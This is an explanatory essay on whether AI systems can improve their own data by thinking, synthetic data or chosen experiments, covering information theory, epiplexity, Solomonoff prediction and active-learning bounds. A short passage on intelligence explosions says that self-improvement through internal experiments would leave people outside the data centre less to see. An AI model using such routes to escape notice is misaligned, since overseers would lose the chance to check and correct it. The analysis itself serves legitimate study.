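# Whether an AI system can improve its own data without waiting on the world

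## What the question is and where it came from

An AI system needs data about whatever it predicts, such as the weather, the course of a disease or the behaviour of a computer program. Whether it can improve that data itself or must wait for the world to supply more depends on the subject. A chess program can check a million lines of play overnight because the rules determine where each line leads. A program that predicts what a drug does to people over ten years might do so well from chemistry and short trials, but nobody would know whether it was right until people had taken the drug for that long.

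Most subjects lie somewhere between chess and the ten-year drug trial. A test of new software takes seconds or hours, a cell culture takes days, and a change to a school curriculum takes years. An AI system might shorten these waits by thinking harder, producing data itself, choosing what to observe or running experiments. How much it could shorten them affects forecasts of how quickly AI could improve itself, and the chance that people would notice a dangerous system in time.

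### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target process | The part of the world a system is trying to predict | How Alzheimer's disease progresses |
| Passive learning | Learning from observations the learner did not choose or cause | Reading old hospital records |
| Active learning | Learning in which the learner chooses which observations to obtain next | Requesting scans of the patients whose diagnosis is least certain |
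| Intervention | Setting some variable in the target process oneself and observing what follows | Giving a drug to half the patients, picked at random |
| Synthetic data | Training data that comes from a model or program, not from a recording of the target process | Patient histories that a language model writes |
| Verifier | A procedure that checks reliably whether an answer is right | A proof checker, which tests every step of a mathematical proof |
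| Simulator | A program that imitates the target process and can run in its place | A computer model of how a drug spreads through the body |

Verifiers and simulators both let a system practise without interacting with the world, but a simulator can teach it errors that a good verifier would not. A program that correctly applies the rules of chess cannot be wrong about who has won, because those rules define the game. A simulator of the body, however, is based on someone's theory of the body and includes that theory's mistakes.

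Jack Clark describes a test that illustrates several of these terms. An AI agent receives a sample of unknown material, the results of one heating experiment and a simulator of how heat moves through the sample. It can design four more experiments, and must then report the material's thermal properties and predict a measurement it cannot run. The simulator may be wrong in ways the agent does not know about. For example, the real sample might contain a glued joint or lose heat through its sides. The agent might discover such a joint by heating the real sample, but not by rerunning the simulator, whose equations leave it out.

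### The limiting argument

The case for thinking that data holds back self-improvement has four steps.

1. What a system can predict about a target process has a ceiling, and the data it holds sets that ceiling.
2. New data about the process comes only from contact with it: somebody or something has to observe it or act on it.
3. Contact takes time, money and often permission.
4. So a system that improves itself by getting better data can improve only at the pace of the world.

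Each step of this argument can be questioned. A system may still have a lot to learn from what it already has before it reaches its limit. And "the pace of the world" depends on what the system is learning about, since feedback from a patient takes years but feedback from a piece of software takes milliseconds.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different steps. Theorems about calculation, thought experiments and tests with old data bear on step 1, because they show how much a learner can still get from data it already has. Games, mathematics and programming test step 2, since a verifier or simulator can often replace contact with the world in those fields. Theorems about intervention also bear on step 2 and mostly strengthen it, because they show that some facts can't be learned by watching, however long one watches. Theorems about choosing observations and controlled experiments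 that compare acting with watching bear on step 3, because they show how much contact a good learner can avoid. The record of laboratories, driverless cars and workplaces shows what the remaining contact requires. Forecasts of AI progress address step 4.

### From Good's "explosion" to Kelly's "thinkism"

The limiting argument began as a reply to the claim that machines could design ever better machines. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. Good gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every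 intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

The inference assumes that design is entirely intellectual work. If designing a better machine also requires building trial versions and testing them, the pace doesn't depend on intellect alone. The abstract of Good's 1965 paper hints at this difficulty when it says that people need to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both, to design an ultraintelligent machine.

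Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked this picture in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that no reader, however intelligent, can find out how cells age by studying all the existing literature and thinking about it. The literature lacks the necessary data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argues that no AI could think over every past fission experiment and produce working nuclear fusion in a day. Without a collider, he adds, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles.

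Kelly's claim is narrower than the examples might suggest. In The Technium, Kelly accepts that people can probably build a machine smarter than themselves, quite possibly before 2045, and that it would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. Kelly disputes the idea that a flood of discoveries would follow within a day or even a year of the machine's arrival. Someone could agree that no AI will cure ageing in a week and still expect one to make a century's worth of medical progress in a decade.

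Nine years later, Kelly (2017) used the argument directly against Good's loop, claiming that thought alone cannot make smarter minds because that too takes experiments, data, and trial and error. Kelly also argued that simulation would not remove the need for them. A simulator runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than a body. People also have to test a simulator against its subject, at the subject's own speed.

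Kelly's point about testing is a good one, but the point about leaving things out proves less than Kelly needs. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead in a fraction of a second, with a model that omits nearly everything about the Moon except its motion, because nearly everything else makes no difference. A simulator has to leave out the right things. Astronomers learned which omissions are safe through long observation, and nobody has a comparable list for the ageing cell. Kelly ends by granting that the whole case could be wrong.

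An early blog reply, *Think Twice* (2013), separates two questions that "thinkism" treats as one: how hard it is to reach a conclusion from given data, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. It illustrates the first with cases in which people had all the pieces long before anyone put them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. Such discoveries look easier in hindsight because we now know which pieces mattered. Dario Amodei gives a more recent example in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be a general tool for editing genes. If that delay was mostly a failure to see the possibility, better thinking could have removed much of it.

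*Think Twice* also argues that a more intelligent agent needs less information to reach a given conclusion. This is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill or accuracy. *Think Twice* gives the example of a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, about 168 bits of information, which half the people in one study identified correctly. But those people already knew what Napoleon looked like, and the 168 bits only had to pick out his face from the many they had learned over years of seeing pictures. The example therefore shows how much a learner can do with a little new data when it already has a lot of old data. Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a falling apple takes the argument to its extreme.

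On the second question, *Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run each one more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones. It supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. These figures are only illustrative, but they put the disagreement in a form that evidence can settle.

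### A formal version

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restated the limiting argument in mathematical terms, as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence $I$ as the effort that goes into improving it, $O$, divided by its resistance to improvement, $R$, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

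Suppose the system works on itself, so that effort $O$ rises with intelligence $I$: $O = \alpha I + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the contribution of outside researchers. If resistance $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, which is the explosion. If $R$ instead rises linearly with intelligence, the growth rate settles towards a constant and there is no explosion. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on how resistance changes as the system improves.

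Benthall looks for an answer in one task, prediction, on the grounds that getting more intelligent about a subject involves predicting it better. An ideal predictor follows Bayes' rule,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

where $H$ is a hypothesis, $D$ is the data, and $P(H)$, the prior, is how probable the hypothesis seemed before the data came in. Such a predictor can improve in four respects. It can compute the rule more accurately, but not better than perfectly. It can compute faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but Benthall counts that as luck, because by definition the prior holds only what the system has not learned from data. That leaves better data, and to collect more of it a system has to interact with the phenomenon in question. Benthall marks the difficulty of doing so as unknown, since it depends on the environment.

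The model shows that ceilings exist but not how high they are. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that better AI software alone could match the effect of roughly ten trillion times more computing power before reaching its limits. That is a rough guess, but a ceiling anywhere near that high would restrain very little for a long time. Benthall's treatment of the prior also obscures how data about one thing can inform expectations about another. For example, a system that has studied ten thousand drugs has well-founded expectations about the next one. Step 2 of the limiting argument is too strict if it means that a system can learn about a process only from that process. Benthall does not call the argument decisive, but the paper still concludes that worry about an explosion is misplaced.

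### Four ways to better data

Benthall's phrase "better data" covers several activities, and they call for very different amounts of contact with the world.

An AI system needs no new contact with the world to clean or re-analyse the data it already holds. It can filter junk out of a collection of text, correct for a biased sample, or fit a better model to an old clinical trial. It can also generate data without new contact by running a simulator, or by writing thousands of practice problems and keeping only the solutions that pass a verifier, so long as the simulator or verifier is sound.

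Choosing observations requires contact with the world, but may require less of it, since ten well-chosen scans can be more useful than a thousand routine ones. Intervening is more demanding, because the system, or somebody acting for it, has to change the target process. People who would allow observation may refuse to allow intervention.

Which of these helps depends on what the data lacks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes data quantity (more of the kind already held, such as more encyclopedia articles), data quality (better examples of skills the data already shows, such as an expert's worked solutions to hard problems) and data coverage (skills or facts the data does not yet show, such as how to run the machines in a factory). Filtering improves quality. Generation can increase quantity, and can also improve quality if a verifier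 removes the errors. Coverage is the hardest to improve, because if no record of the factory exists, there is nothing to filter, and a generator with no information about the machines will produce made-up descriptions of them.

Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to a common saying among biologists that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more of it or improve it. In his view, this treats AI as only a data analyst. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new instruments. Such a system would use all four routes. Amodei still accepts much of Kelly's case: cells and animals run at a fixed speed, particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Such sequences take serial time,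 meaning time spent on steps that must happen in order, which extra copies of the AI cannot shorten.

### Why the answer matters

Davidson and colleagues describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI could improve AI software, where the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. It could design better chips, but getting a new design into factories and producing useful numbers of chips takes many months. Or AI and robots could build more chip factories, which takes years. A software intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating progress that comes from the software loop alone, with roughly fixed hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that this loop could sustain accelerating progress, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

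They expect AI companies to automate software work first, partly because the companies can generate all the data they need for it themselves. For AI research, the target process takes place inside the company. If they are right, the limiting argument is weak where Good's loop would start, even if it stays strong for medicine or manufacturing. A system could then become very good at AI research while still knowing little more than people do about ageing. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that this skill would not then carry over quickly to the rest of the economy. Tom Davidson of Forethought disagreed the same year.

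Good saw the safety problem from the start. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes. If AI has to improve through slow contact with the world, people have longer to find out whether that condition holds. They may also see this contact through orders for laboratory work, applications for trials or requests for access to records, and whoever grants the access can refuse. If a system can get most of what it needs from data it already holds and from experiments on its own software, people outside the data centre may have much less to see.

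## Theory: what calculation can add to data already held

A system's data limits what it can predict, but this restricts a real learner much less than it seems to. The argument for a limit on what calculation can add to data starts from this claim. The data processing inequality in information theory is the exact version of it.

### The data processing inequality

Let $W$ be some fact about the world that a learner wants to know, and $D$ the data it holds. Let $D'$ be anything the learner computes from $D$, such as a summary, a fitted model or a million simulated cases. Then

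$$I(W;D') \le I(W;D)$$

The mutual information $I(W;D)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. It is zero if $D$ is independent of $W$. The inequality holds whenever the computation has access to $W$ only through $D$.

The proof is short. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, count the information in $D$ and $D'$ together in two ways:

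$$I(W;D) + I(W;D' \mid D) = I(W;D') + I(W;D \mid D')$$

The bar means "given", so $I(W;D' \mid D)$ is the information about $W$ that $D'$ adds for someone who already has $D$. This is zero because $D'$ came from $D$ alone. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(W;D')$ cannot exceed $I(W;D)$. This holds even if a simulation uses random numbers. They have no connection with $W$, so $D$ plus the random numbers holds no more information about $W$ than $D$ did.

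Suppose, for example, that $W$ is a coin's probability of landing heads, and 100 real tosses give 54 heads. The learner's estimate is 0.54. For a coin near fair, the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tosses, or 0.05 here. A range of two standard errors either way runs from 0.44 to 0.64, so the coin may well be fair.

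Now the learner simulates 10,000 tosses of a coin with probability 0.54 and adds them to the real ones. The same formula gives a standard error of about 0.005 and a range from 0.53 to 0.55, which seems to rule out a fair coin. But the simulated tosses average about 0.54 only because the learner put that number into the simulator. If the true figure is 0.50, more simulated tosses will only narrow the range around the wrong number. The standard error from the real tosses is still 0.05, and to halve it the learner needs 400 real tosses in all.

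### Training on one's own output

The same reasoning applies to a language model trained on its own text. Li and colleagues call such a loop "information-closed" if nothing from outside affects which text the model writes or keeps. If $W$ is the world and $Z_t$ is the model after round $t$, then $I(W;Z_{t+1}) \le I(W;Z_t)$, so no round can increase the model's information about the world. The best-known symptom is model collapse, in which the model's output narrows over repeated rounds.

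Li and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained a model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation. They then retrained it repeatedly on its own verdicts. Each round it accepted fewer of the same replies, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked reasonable at every step, so no one could have detected the drift from inside the loop.

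An outside signal $S$ changes the sum. The learner now has $D$ and $S$, and

$$I(W;D,S) = I(W;D) + I(W;S \mid D)$$

The last term is what the signal adds for someone who already has the data. The signal could be a laboratory result, the outcome of running code, or the verdicts of a grader that stays fixed while the model changes. In the coin example, the signal would be another real toss.

This account does not explain why chess programs improve so much by playing themselves. The rules of chess determine the result of every possible game, so a learner that has the rules already has those results in principle. A verifier that reports who won therefore adds nothing by this measure, and $I(W;S \mid D)$ is zero. Since the programs do improve, they must be gaining something that mutual information does not measure.

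### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same puzzle. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method are simple to describe, but what AlphaZero learned takes megabytes to store. Finzi and colleagues argue that standard measures of information don't capture this gain because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would learn nothing new by running a program it already has.

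A real learner can have all the information it needs and still have most of the work left to do. For example, the product of two large prime numbers fully determines the two primes, so anyone who has the product has complete information about them. Finding the primes may still take years of computing.

To measure what a limited learner can get from data, Finzi and colleagues fix a time budget $T$. They consider every program $P$ that runs within the budget and assigns probabilities to the data, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

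$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(D)]\,\big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help, which is small if the program predicts the data well. The two parts of the best description then get separate names:

$$S_T(D) = |P^*| \qquad\qquad H_T(D) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(D)]$$

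Epiplexity, $S_T$, is the amount of structure that a learner with this budget can find. Time-bounded entropy, $H_T$, is the amount that still looks random to it. A record of fair coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, since the best program for it is the very short one that treats all sequences as equally likely. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either. English text has a lot of epiplexity, because a long program full of grammar and facts shortens the encoding of the text by more bits than the program itself takes up.

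Calculation can increase both quantities. Finzi and colleagues prove this for entropy using pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. If the seed has $k$ bits and the output has $n$, the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly $n-k$ bits. This extra information is useless for learning because it looks like noise.

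For useful structure, the evidence is experimental. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and that change step by step according to a fixed rule about neighbouring cells. They ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

| Rule | What it produces | What the models learned |
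|---|---|---|
| 15 | Simple repeating patterns | Everything, almost at once; little epiplexity |
| 30 | Apparent noise | Nothing; high entropy, almost no epiplexity |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable patterns | More and more as computing increased; high epiplexity |

All three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computing to run, so whether generated data is worth learning from depends heavily on what generates it.

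A follow-up with rule 54 suggests what the models were learning. Models that had to predict the last row directly lacked the computing power to apply the rule 48 times, so they apparently learned shortcuts, such as how moving patterns behave when they collide. Models that could write out the rows in between suddenly did better once they had enough computing power, using a much simpler program that was probably the rule itself. The shortcuts were true of rule 54, but only models short of computing power needed them.

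Another experiment reordered existing data without adding any. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games, with either the moves first and the final position last, or the reverse. Working out the final position from the moves is easy, but when the position comes first, a model has to infer how the game could have reached it. The position-first order gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models trained on either order solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the position-first order were much better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

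None of this breaks the data processing inequality. What the models learned about rule 54 was true because that rule defined the world they were predicting. If they had instead been predicting an epidemic, using data generated from someone's guess about how it spreads, they would have learned the guess in great detail, whether or not it was right. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task. They also calculate that the amount of structure a learner can extract from a fixed dataset levels off as computing power grows, at a point that depends on the dataset's size.

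### How much real learners leave behind

This theory matters in practice because today's AI systems fall well short of extracting everything from their data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) gave language models only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and tested how far extra computing could go. The usual methods, training larger models and repeating the text more times, soon failed. Past a certain point, the models began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text.

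Two changes fixed much of this. One was a penalty against memorising, which had to be 30 times stronger than usual for the largest models. The other was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination. They also estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, so at that rate a fivefold increase would take more than fifty years.

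In a test with mathematical text, fairly simple changes let an average of several models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the standard method trained on 73 billion.

Kim and colleagues found that error fell as single models grew, but they estimated that it would never fall below 3.43 on the scale they used. Averaging many models lowered that limit to 3.27. A better method can thus show that an apparent limit came from the old method, but each method still had its own limit. The fivefold figure is extrapolated from small models to unlimited computing, so it is weak evidence of the exact gain for the largest models.

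### Knowledge a model has but does not use

A model can also improve by making better use of what it has already learned. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model cannot create information by training on itself, but they argue that it can still bring out "hidden knowledge" because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A language model can quickly calculate the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

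Huang and colleagues call their remedy "sharpening". The model writes many answers to a question and keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability. It can then train on the answers it kept, so that it learns to produce such answers directly. They tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks, with 50 answers per question. It often did better than the ordinary method of choosing the most probable word at each step, even though it used no information about which answers were right.

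This works only if the model tends to be more confident in correct answers. A model that is confidently wrong about a date will become more confident in the wrong date. The simplest version also requires the model to give good answers reasonably often already, since 50 attempts will rarely include an answer that turns up once in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that a version designed to explore unusual answers can avoid this second requirement, though it still relies on the model's own confidence.

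*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) tests the hidden-knowledge idea in an even simpler setting, where models trained on text they had produced with no prompt, verifier or teacher. A model's own text helped it most, and text from a closely related model helped more than text from a stronger but unrelated one. If the benefit came from new information, the stronger model's text should have helped more. The result fits the view that self-training brings back abilities the model already had.

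Self-training helps much less when the data lacks coverage. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) examines programs that learn to classify cases from synthetic data. The usual guarantees about learning carry over if the synthetic cases cover the real ones well enough, but training does not constrain how a program classifies real cases that the synthetic ones leave out. A program trained on synthetic scans of adults could be right about every adult and wrong about every child, and nothing in its training would distinguish it from a program that was right about both.

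### An ideal passive predictor

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, addressed how little data a perfect passive learner would need. His predictor assigns a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ to every computer program that could have produced the data so far, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then predicts the next observation by a weighted vote of these programs.

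Suppose the data is a stream of zeros and ones from a process $\mu$ that some program can compute. Let $M$ be the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the next bit being 1, and $\mu$ the true probability. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's bound on the total error over an endless stream:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\big] < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

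$K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the process, and $O(1)$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. The total is finite, so the predictor's probabilities must approach the true ones. If the process involves no chance, the bound limits the number of mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 times the length of any program that produces the stream. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most about 1,400 mistakes, however long it runs.

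Earlier data can reduce the number of mistakes still to come. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the example of a stream that repeats one image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on the predictor's errors is at first proportional to that length, but once the predictor has seen the image, the bound on further errors is very small. If the process later changes in a way that the past gives no hint of, however, the earlier data helps little and the bound stays almost as high as it was at the start.

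This is encouraging for anyone who thinks intelligence can replace data, and Yudkowsky's falling apple supposes a learner close to this ideal. But nobody can build the ideal learner because, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains, no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly. A program can approach them in the limit, but its predictions may get worse before they get better, so its user can never tell how close they are.

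The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not how long they take. If each observation takes a millisecond, 1,400 mistakes could be over in seconds, but if each takes a year and the observations have to come one after another, the mistakes would take at least 1,400 years. The bound doesn't specify when the mistakes will come either, so a long run of success does not prove that they are over.

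The limiting argument's most important omission is that the predictor is tested only on cases that appear in its data. Suppose a hospital never gives a certain drug to children. A predictor of the hospital's records will make no mistakes about what the drug does to children, because the records never show it. The theories that the drug is safe for children and that it is harmful to them fit the records equally well. The predictor can rank them only by the length of their programs, and more of the same records would not help.

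### Where only measurement helps

In some processes, even a learner that knows the laws perfectly needs fresh measurements. A process is chaotic if small differences in its present state grow exponentially. Let $\delta_0$ be the error in measuring the present state, $\Delta$ the largest error a forecaster can accept, and $\lambda$ the rate at which errors grow. After time $t$ the error is about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. It reaches $\Delta$ at the forecast horizon

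$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose measurements are 100 times finer than the acceptable error can forecast about 13 days ahead. Each further tenfold improvement in the measurements adds only 6.6 days. To forecast 60 days ahead, the measurements would have to be about a billion times finer than the acceptable error.

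The formula already assumes that the forecaster has the right equations and unlimited time to solve them, so greater intelligence doesn't remove the limit. A cleverer forecaster might estimate the present state better from the same instruments, but it would still gain 6.6 days for each tenfold improvement, and the data processing inequality limits how much the estimate could improve. To keep its forecast accurate, it has to keep observing. According to *Predictability in the large*, it needs new information at the rate errors grow. When errors double every two days, that is one bit every two days for each independent way the error can grow.

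*Predictability* calls this formula too naive for any realistic system, because $\lambda$ is an average and describes only very small errors. Larger errors may grow at quite different rates, so the 6.6 days is not a reliable estimate for real weather.

Calculation can also reveal a good deal about a chaotic system. Finzi and colleagues point out that a learner that cannot predict the system's exact state far ahead may still learn how often the system visits each kind of state. Similarly, a forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next spring can still give a good estimate of how many wet days that spring will have.

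## Theory: what a learner gains by choosing its observations

Once a learner has learned what it can from its old data, it needs new observations, and it may need far fewer if it can choose them. In the best cases, choosing reduces the number needed from a thousand to ten. In others it barely helps, and a learner that chooses based on a wrong assumption can do worse than one that observes at random.

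### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a compound is harmless below a certain dose and harmful above it. Doses run from 0 to 1, the unknown cut-off is $\theta$, and testing a dose shows whether it does harm. The learner wants to locate $\theta$ to within 0.001.

A passive learner receives results for doses that someone else picked at random. Only the highest harmless dose and the lowest harmful one matter, since $\theta$ lies between them. With $n$ random doses, neighbouring doses are about $1/n$ apart on average, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 results.

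An active learner can use binary search. It tests 0.5 first. If that dose does harm, $\theta$ is lower and the next test is at 0.25; if not, the next test is at 0.75. Each test halves the range that could contain $\theta$, so after 10 tests the range is $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1,024, wide. To locate $\theta$ to within $\varepsilon$, the passive learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ results and the active learner about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is a millionth, the passive learner needs about a million results and the active learner about 20.

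The difference comes from how predictable the results are. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and every test in a binary search carries a full bit because, as far as the learner knows, both results are equally likely. A passive learner that has already narrowed $\theta$ to a range 0.01 wide can predict the result for 99 out of 100 random doses, so those results give it no new information.

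*Think Twice* used the same figures, ten experiments against a thousand, to compare a higher intelligence with a lesser one, but binary search takes very little intelligence. Programmers routinely use it to find which of a thousand versions of a program introduced a bug. Human researchers already choose their experiments, so an AI system's advantage over them would be smaller than its advantage over a passive learner.

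### Choosing from a pool and inventing queries

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares passive learning with two kinds of active learning. In one, the learner has a pool of cases without their outcomes and chooses which outcomes to request, as a hospital might choose which patients to scan. In the other, the learner can invent any case, as a chemist might make a compound that has never existed. Inventing a case is often an intervention, because somebody has to create it.

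When looking for a cut-off, a learner does about as well choosing cases from a large pool as inventing its own, because the pool will contain a dose close to any it would invent. This changes when each case has two measurements, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The cases are then points on a plane, and a linear classifier is a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The table shows how the number of outcomes a learner needs grows in the worst case. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of cases the learner is allowed to get wrong.

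| What the learner has to find | Passive | Choosing from a pool | Inventing queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| A straight line across a plane | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| An interval, such as a harmful range of doses | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ |

An example shows why the pool fails for lines. If 100 cases are evenly spaced around a circle and a line cuts off exactly one of them, a learner restricted to those cases rules out only one possibility with each "no" and may have to ask 99 times. A learner that can invent cases can ask about points on a much larger circle, which the same line divides almost in half. A binary search around that circle shows which way the line faces, so the learner can identify the case that the line cuts off in about a dozen queries.

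Wang and Dughmi's general proof for the plane uses the related fact that if three points have the same label, so does every point in the triangle between them. A few well-placed queries can therefore settle a fixed fraction of the remaining cases. By contrast, an interval has no effect beyond its ends, so a learner can't detect it from a distance.

Cases that a learner invents may be unnatural or hard to interpret, as Wang and Dughmi note. For example, a person asked to label a computer-made image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may have no right answer to give. The learner also still needs a sample of ordinary cases, or it could learn a lot about cases that never arise.

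A learner that must choose its queries from a pool can use knowledge from earlier work in place of the freedom to invent cases. Black, Larsen and Mazumdar (2025) show in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* that a learner can label all $n$ cases in a pool with on the order of $D + \log n$ queries if it already knows that the dividing line faces in one of $D$ directions. With ten possible directions and a million cases, that is about 30 queries, ignoring constants, while a learner without this knowledge might need on the order of a million.

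A sufficiently rich pool can also replace inventing cases. Sharma (2026) proves in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* that a learner choosing from a pool needs almost as few outcomes as one that invents its cases, if the pool keeps growing, its cases turn up in every region of the space, and they don't pile up along any single line or plane. The 100 cases on the circle don't meet these conditions because the pool has no cases anywhere else. However, the learner may have to look through a very large number of cases. With three or more measurements per case, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every source that meets the conditions, and Sharma's method needs a pool that grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Searching that many cases could still be worthwhile for an AI system with billions of stored records whose outcomes are expensive to check.

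### Hidden narrow regions

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define a number that determines whether choosing cases from a pool can exponentially reduce the number of answers a learner needs when every answer is correct. This star number, $s$, depends on how candidate rules differ from a starting rule, such as "no dose is harmful", on a set of cases. For each case in the set, some other candidate rule must disagree with the starting rule on that case and agree with it on the rest. The star number is the size of the largest such set, over all possible starting rules.

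For cut-offs the star number is 2, with one case on each side of the cut-off. A third case would be on the same side as one of these but farther from the cut-off, so moving the cut-off past it would also change the verdict on the nearer case. For intervals the star number is infinite, because an interval can be narrow enough to contain any one case and miss the rest. If every interval must be at least $w$ wide, the star number is about $2/w$, or about 200 for a width of 0.01. Hanneke and Yang prove that the learner needs a multiple of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ outcomes when the star number is finite, and at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$, much like a passive learner, when it is infinite.

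Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 gene variants makes a drug dangerous, and the learner doesn't know which. Each safe result rules out one variant. The learner may need 999 tests, however clever it is, because it has no reason to suspect one variant more than another. Knowledge of what the genes do could shorten the list, but it would have to come from earlier data.

A learner could also benefit from asking about a whole region of cases at once, which *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies. If one test could show whether any of 500 variants is dangerous, binary search would work again and 10 tests would be enough. Whether such a test exists depends on the target process. A laboratory can mix many blood samples and test the mixture for a virus, but tests that must be run on the patients themselves can't be combined this way.

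The star number does not determine what a learner can do with invented queries, since it is infinite for lines across a plane. Wang and Dughmi leave open what does, but they rule out one natural answer, the number of observations needed to confirm the right labels for someone who already knows them. They construct a set of candidate rules for which two well-chosen observations are always enough to do this, yet a learner that does not know the labels needs far more than a logarithmic number of queries. An experiment that looks decisive in hindsight may therefore have been very hard to find beforehand.

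### Noise

Every answer in these examples was correct. In practice, the same dose may harm one patient and not another, or an instrument may misread. If answers are wrong only occasionally, say one time in ten, the learner can repeat a test or ask about several similar cases and take the majority answer. This takes more queries but preserves the exponential saving, provided the right rule is among the candidates.

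The saving disappears when outcomes are close to a coin toss. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) explains this with a lower bound that Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006. Suppose there is only one kind of case, and its outcome is "yes" with a probability of either $1/2 + \varepsilon$ or $1/2 - \varepsilon$. To find out which, a learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, or 10,000 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Choosing doesn't help because there is only one kind of case to observe. Kääriäinen concluded that we should not expect exponential savings from realistic active learners.

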